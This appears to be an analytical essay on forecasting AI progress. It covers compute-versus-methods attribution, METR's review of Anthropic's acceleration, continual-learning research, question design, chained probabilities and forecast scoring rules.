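Outsiders estimate compute from clues such as a company's supply of chips, the length of a run, and a model's price and speed. They then use the estimate to divide progress between two sources:

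total gain = growth in compute × gain from better methods

Suppose that matching a new model with the old methods would take 100 times the old model's compute. If outsiders believe the lab used 20 times the old model's compute, they will credit better methods with the remaining factor of 5. If the lab actually used 4 times as much, better methods contributed a factor of 25, and their share of the progress on a log scale was 70 per cent rather than 35. Because the total is fixed, overestimating compute growth by any factor means underestimating the contribution of methods by the same factor.

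The error distorts the split only if it changes over time. If outsiders had overestimated every Claude model's compute by the same factor, their growth estimate would still be correct, and so would the split. The risk is greatest when a lab stops disclosing details, because people then extend the old growth rate and their estimates become less accurate with each model.

A forecaster who made this mistake would overestimate how much progress slows when compute growth slows. Several of the 2025 forecasts about RL relied on arguments about when labs would run out of affordable compute. If most of the gains come from methods, compute limits matter less than they seem, at least for the final training run. They still matter for research. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for research, since researchers need chips to test new methods. It may be more useful to track a lab's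 total research compute, which outsiders also have to estimate.

Outside experiments can't easily correct the split. A run of 10^26 operations uses ten million times as much compute as Patel and Han's experiment, and the methods and data that matter most at that scale may be ones no lab has described.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

An AI company can reduce this limit by giving a few outsiders access to internal information. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

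They compared Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, with 1.3× or 3× no surprise |
| Anthropic's capability index (AECI) | 1.9×, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5× to 2.8× |
| AECI, with other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
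| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

METR says the lower figure in the last row could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

An outsider could have come fairly close to these numbers. Epoch's public scores, quoted earlier, imply that Anthropic's progress sped up by a factor of 1.4 or 1.7 after Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on whether the period ends with Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5. Both figures are well within METR's range, so eleven weeks inside the company did not greatly change the estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress.

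Access helped more with the question of what caused the speed-up. According to dprkay, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. No outsider could have said that with confidence, particularly when public estimates of Anthropic's compute were too high. METR also estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain and thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. That leaves some room for nostalgebraist's view that large-scale RL arrived late at Anthropic.

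### Most of the evidence stayed private

Readers can't check the part about causes because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to share its broadest conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

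Anthropic's reason for redacting is sensible, but it makes this kind of forecasting harder. Information about which methods work helps competitors, and it is also what someone needs to predict the next large gain. A company can tell the public how fast it is progressing with little risk, but the more a fact reveals about the direction, the more likely the company is to remove it. For example, dprkay notes that an Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favours an explanation that appears only as a "redacted non-AI factor". It might be a new training method or something as ordinary as a change in staffing.

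A forecaster has to rely on METR's word for its conclusion. That conclusion deserves more weight than the same opinion from someone without access, because METR saw the data and had no payment at stake, but less weight than a published analysis, because nobody else can check it for mistakes. Much of the evidence was also open to several interpretations, so other researchers with the same access could have reached a different view.

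Information also disappears when companies and newspapers summarise it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall was plausible. The two versions are consistent, but a reader of the public one would have been far more surprised in November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it.

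News coverage simplified METR's findings in turn. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's comparison spanned a year and a half, covered only well-specified tasks, and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A forecaster who uses the headline figure should at least include that range.

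### What insiders couldn't see either

Complete access to a lab's losses would still have left a large gap in an outside forecast. When OpenAI released its record, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI reported only afterward that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

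Kaplan says that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Loss is much less useful for forecasting particular abilities, because it averages over every token in the test. Suppose one token in 10,000 can be predicted well only by following a long mathematical argument. If a new model raises the probability it assigns to those tokens from 0.1 to 0.9, its loss on each of them falls by 2.2, but the average falls by only 0.0002. That is about 1 per cent of a year's progress at OpenAI's old pace, far too little to notice. A model could also lower the average by much more by getting better at guessing variable names.

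Later training widens the gap. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had almost the same pretraining loss, but OpenAI spent the 14 months between them learning how to get more out of RL. Someone who knew only the two losses would have had no reason to expect the models to differ.

Even with hindsight, METR's researchers have only a hypothesis about why OpenAI's loss shows a break in early 2026 while the capability indexes don't. They published it as a note that received less review than METR's usual research.

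## How can the evidence be combined into one forecast?

Priors, small experiments, expert opinion and lab signals each give only part of the answer, so a forecaster has to combine them into a single probability. Continual learning is a good example to work through because some well-informed people expect it to produce the next large gain, while others think it is unnecessary.

### What continual learning is

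A continual learner keeps improving from its own experience after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why language models mostly don't. When developers release a model, they freeze its weights, the adjustable values set in training. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is looking up stored notes. Further training can add new knowledge, but it tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

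One way around this is to leave a model's weights unchanged and give it an external memory. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) did this in *Learning on the Job*, with a memory that turns each finished task into written rules. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 both succeeded more often as the memory filled, while their success rates without it stayed flat. All three researchers work at The Memory Company, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

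Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, provide one. They gave AI systems series of related tasks in six fields. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, and should need fewer queries as it learns its way around. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Asawa and colleagues compared each system's average reward with and without memory of the earlier tasks:

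share of available gain = (reward with memory − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has captured 15 of the 60 available points, or 25 per cent. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of its earlier attempts in its context, captured 25.4 per cent. Purpose-built memory systems did worse, and the most expensive captured 8.6 per cent.

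Frozen models are quickly getting better at learning from practice. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported little sign of learning when models played an obscure game repeatedly and took notes. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other frontier models gained two or three.

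Changing the weights is more ambitious, and the evidence for it comes from smaller tests. In November 2025, Google researchers presented HOPE, a model in which some layers change quickly and others slowly. It beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but its largest version had only 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such methods were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) adds a phase in which the model takes in little or no new data. During this phase, the model switches on unused parameters, copies into them what its faster-changing parts have learned, and trains on material it has generated.

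Few studies directly compare weight updates with learning in context. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found that weight updates carried over better to later tasks and caused less forgetting, but they tested only one task. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods. Those that only rewrote the model's instructions adapted quickly to each new stage but then did worse on later tasks. RL adapted best when facts changed, but was easily misled by errors in the reward. The study concludes that continual learning is not a single capability, so a forecast has to specify which kind it covers.

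### Does anyone need it?

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, called continual learning a "huge bottleneck". He had spent over a hundred hours building tools from language models and found that the models, unlike an employee, didn't improve with feedback. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added that if labs were close to a model that learned as people do, they would have little reason to train so many separate skills into it beforehand. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* forecasts a breakthrough in this same direction.

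Lambert disagrees and, on his blog Interconnects, calls this a systems problem. He expects more context and better retrieval to make language models look "indistinguishable from continual learning", perhaps by 2027. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, and by February 2026 he doubted that solving it was strictly necessary.

*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* gives a reason to think notes will stop being enough. It argues that a model with fixed weights would have to reproduce, using only its temporary activations, what another learner achieves by changing its weights over millions of steps. This objection is strongest for work that takes months or years, so experiments on ten board games or 40 database questions can't test it.

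### A question that someone can settle

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". The year is nearly over, and whether he was right depends on what he meant. Even a developer's routine updates can count as continual learning. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes it as something providers do centrally, every few weeks or months.

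| Possible meaning | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The developer updates the model every few weeks or months | True before Douglas made the forecast |
| The model does better on later tasks by keeping notes | True on some tasks |
| A company retrains a model on its users' work every few hours | The coding company Cursor has done this |
| A model learns a job as well as a new employee does | Nobody has shown this |

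Lambert and Patel could both claim to have been right under this wording. If models with excellent notes became good colleagues, Lambert would say that scaling had been enough, and Patel would say that learning on the job had been the breakthrough.

A tighter question might read:

> By 31 December 2029, will one of the three developers with the highest ECI scores have on general sale a model that updates its weights at least weekly from its work for customers and gets a compute-equivalent gain of at least tenfold from those updates?

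The baseline for "tenfold" is the same developer's frozen model, with the best notes and the longest context the developer offers. The answer is yes if that frozen model would need at least ten times the learner's training compute to match the learner's average reward on an agreed set of task series. The learner's training compute includes any compute it uses to update its weights.

The question measures reward rather than improvement because a weak system can show a large improvement. On Continual Learning Bench, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad captured 18.2 per cent of its available gain, but its reward covered only 3.5 per cent of the gap between GPT-5.4's score without memory and the maximum.

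Three people named in advance would decide the answer by majority vote before 31 March 2030, and it would be no if they lacked the evidence to say yes. They would need to know the developer's training compute, which probably requires the kind of access METR had at Anthropic. The forecaster therefore has to allow for the possibility that a model meets every condition but no outsider can measure it.

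The question should also specify what happens if the test changes. Epoch AI revised its board-game benchmark three times in two months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had suddenly scored much higher by exploiting one card that bypasses much of the planning the game requires, so Epoch banned the card. A bet on the highest score could have paid out because of that card. Settings also affect scores. Making GPT-5.5 summarise its context sooner raised its score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, about as much as most frontier models gained from practice. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, a public leaderboard, could supply independent scores, but the panel would still have to specify the version and settings.

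### Multiplying the steps

Four things have to happen for the answer to be yes. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each is conditional on all the earlier steps succeeding.

| Step | Probability | Directions left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Works in small tests | 0.5 | 500 |
| Survives scaling | 0.4 | 200 |
| Reaches a tenfold gain | 0.2 | 40 |
| Is in use by the date | 0.7 | 28 |

The result is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.028, or about 3 per cent.

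To pass the small tests, weight updates must beat a frozen model with good notes on several kinds of task, and independent researchers must confirm the result. Fallah and colleagues' single task provides some of this evidence. The 0.4 reflects how often gains shrink in larger models. The 0.2 matches the earlier list of adopted methods, where two in ten reached tenfold once reasoning models were included, but it may be too high because that list contained only methods that had turned out to matter.

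A method that passed the first three steps could still miss the date because of safety concerns. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warns that tests done before release may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Users could also teach such a model to behave badly.

### Adding a signal from a lab

Suppose a leading lab starts building a service that stores separately updated weights for each customer, and that a lab is three times as likely to do this if the answer to the question will be yes as if it will be no. This evidence triples the odds of yes from 28:972 to 84:972, raising the probability from about 3 to about 8 per cent.

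Most signals are weaker than that because they are evidence about only one step. Suppose a leak reveals good results in small tests, and such a leak is three times as likely if the method works in those tests as if it doesn't. The probability that the method works in small tests rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the whole forecast rises only from 2.8 to 4.2 per cent. Even certainty that the method works in small tests would raise the forecast only to 5.6 per cent.

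A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence twice. Google Research announced Behrouz and colleagues' method in *The sleep framework* on 27 October 2026, but their paper had appeared in June, and a version of it had been public since September 2025.

### One named direction or any direction

Continual learning is only one candidate. Suppose there are ten, including world models and synthetic data, each with the same 2.8 per cent chance of a tenfold gain by the date. If they are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.972^10, or 75 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 25 per cent. A forecaster can therefore think a large gain reasonably likely even though each candidate is unlikely to produce one. News about one candidate also has little effect on the total. If the chance for continual learning rose to 8 per cent, the chance of at least one success would rise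 from 25 to 29 per cent.

The candidates probably aren't independent, since they share researchers, chips and economic conditions. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that AI systems speed up research so much that every candidate has a 19 per cent chance of success, and that otherwise each has a 1 per cent chance. Each candidate's overall chance is still 2.8 per cent. But compared with independent candidates, the chance of at least one success falls from 25 to 17 per cent, and the chance of two or more rises from 3 to 6 per cent, because successes tend to occur together. If all ten were certain to succeed or fail together, the chance of any success would be only 2.8 per cent.

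Competition between methods for compute has the opposite effect. If labs put all their compute into the first method to succeed, no other method could succeed, and the chance of at least one success would be 28 per cent.

The forecast depends heavily on the number of candidates, and nobody has a complete list. If each candidate has a 2.8 per cent chance of delivering a tenfold gain within three years, five independent candidates give a 13 per cent chance of at least one such gain, and 20 give 43 per cent. By comparison, the historical record of three landmarks in 16 years gives about a 40 per cent chance of another within three years, which would take 18 candidates. The two estimates needn't match, since a landmark may bring less than a tenfold gain, but a forecaster who trusts the record should suspect that a list of ten is incomplete.

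*Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a debate between Tsvi and Abram that covers how far to trust the record. Abram points to two changes of method in four years, training on human ratings and then reasoning models. Each raised a limit on the previous method, so he expects labs to find more such changes. Tsvi asks what justifies that expectation. He thinks a very strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, and that people have few of them.

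Abram replies that capability researchers can fail and try again, so they don't need to know in advance which idea will work. That is a good argument for giving "any direction" a much higher probability than a named one. Tsvi's objection is stronger against confident forecasts of AGI, which may need many successes, than against a forecast of one tenfold gain. But two past changes are too small a sample to justify near-certainty.

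### Which input matters most?

The forecast multiplies the estimates for each step, so doubling any one estimate doubles the result, whatever the step's position. A step matters more when the forecaster is less sure about it. The ranges here are again illustrative.

| Step | Estimate | Plausible range | Resulting forecast (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in small tests | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 1.7 to 4.5 |
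| Survives scaling | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 1.4 to 4.9 |
| Reaches a tenfold gain | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.4 | 0.7 to 5.6 |
| Is in use by the date | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 2.0 to 3.6 |

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning through weight updates may be closer than people assume. A reader who agrees might use 0.8 for the small tests, which would raise the forecast to 4.5 per cent. The size of the gain matters more because its range is eightfold. It depends partly on competing methods, since every improvement in notes and memory for frozen models raises the baseline that continual learning has to beat. If Lambert is right, the answer to the forecast question will be no even though models will learn on the job.

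The most influential input isn't always the best one to investigate first. Suppose a lab could commit $100 million to continual learning, and success would be worth $1 billion. It should commit only if the chance of success is above 10 per cent, so at 2.8 per cent it should not. Passing a $1 million small test wouldn't change that decision, because it would raise the chance only to 5.6 per cent. Also passing a $10 million scaling test would raise it to 14 per cent, and the commitment would then be worth $40 million on average, net of its cost.

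Running the scaling test straight away would lose $2 million on average, because only one direction in five would pass. Running the small test first, and the scaling test only if the method passes, would gain $2 million on average, because it would avoid half of the scaling tests.

After both tests, the size of the gain is the most valuable thing to learn. Knowing for certain whether it will reach tenfold would be worth up to $80 million, because the lab could avoid the four in five attempts that would fail. Knowing for certain whether the method will be ready in time would be worth up to $30 million. No experiment gives certainty, but a series of medium-sized runs that shows whether the gain grows with scale could be worth a substantial part of the $80 million.

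### Multiplying too many steps

Multiplying probabilities makes it easy to produce a very low forecast. Ten steps at 90 per cent each give 35 per cent, and ten at 70 per cent give 2.8 per cent, the same as the forecast for continual learning. A forecaster can make almost anything look improbable by dividing the path to it into more and more steps without giving any of them a probability as high as 99 per cent.

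The error usually comes from treating connected steps as independent. Suppose a method has to pass five tests and has a 60 per cent chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all five is 0.6^5, or about 8 per cent. But suppose the results all depend on whether the basic idea is sound, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it is. A sound idea passes each test 95 per cent of the time and an unsound one 25 per cent of the time, so the overall chance of passing each test is still 60 per cent. The chance of passing all five is now about 39 per cent, because a method that passes the first test is probably sound and will probably pass the rest.

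The same mistake is possible with the four steps for continual learning. Of 1,000 directions, 500 pass small tests and 200 of those work at scale, a rate of 0.4 for "survives scaling". Entering 0.2, the share of all 1,000, and multiplying it by 0.5 would count the 500 early failures twice. The forecaster should estimate each step by assuming that every earlier one has succeeded and considering what else would then probably be true. For example, if continual learning had just produced a tenfold gain in a large model, rival labs would be rushing to sell it, so the last step can be as high as 0.7.

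A chain also describes only one path, which can make the forecast too low. If weight updates failed in small tests in 2027 but a different version worked in 2028, the answer could still be yes. The 0.5 therefore has to cover every version someone might try before the deadline. Leaving out steps makes a forecast too high, as in the failed 75 per cent forecast about in-sequence learning, which had four conditions to meet.

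### Scoring the forecast

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A language model's loss on one token is calculated the same way. Lower is better for both the Brier and logarithmic scores.

| Forecast | Brier, if no | Brier, if yes | Logarithmic, if no | Logarithmic, if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 0.001 | 0.941 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
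| 8 per cent | 0.006 | 0.846 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| 25 per cent | 0.063 | 0.563 | 0.29 | 1.39 |

Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, someone who believes the chance is 8 per cent gets the best average score by reporting 8 per cent. The rules differ most on rare events. If a large gain arrives, forecasts of 3 per cent and 0.3 per cent get almost the same Brier score, 0.94 and 0.99, but logarithmic scores of 3.5 and 5.8. The logarithmic score is therefore better for forecasts about paradigms, where the difference between unlikely and nearly impossible matters. However, a single forecast of zero gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score if the event happens, and no later success can offset it.

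A single result is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose the answer to such questions is yes 8 per cent of the time, and one forecaster always says 8 per cent while another always says 3. After ten independent questions, there is a 43 per cent chance that every answer was no, in which case the worse forecaster, who said 3 per cent, would have the better score. It would take about 470 questions for the expected difference in their average Brier scores to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. With the logarithmic score, it would take about 350.

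Forecasts about the separate steps provide evidence sooner. For example, the question "Will a method that updates weights lead the Continual Learning Bench leaderboard by June 2027?" has a near deadline and a probability closer to 50 per cent. If half of such questions resolve yes, it takes about 100 of them to distinguish a forecaster who says 50 per cent from one who says 30. A group that asked five questions about each of 20 directions would have that many results within a year or two, although results for the same direction tend to be correlated and so provide less evidence than independent ones.
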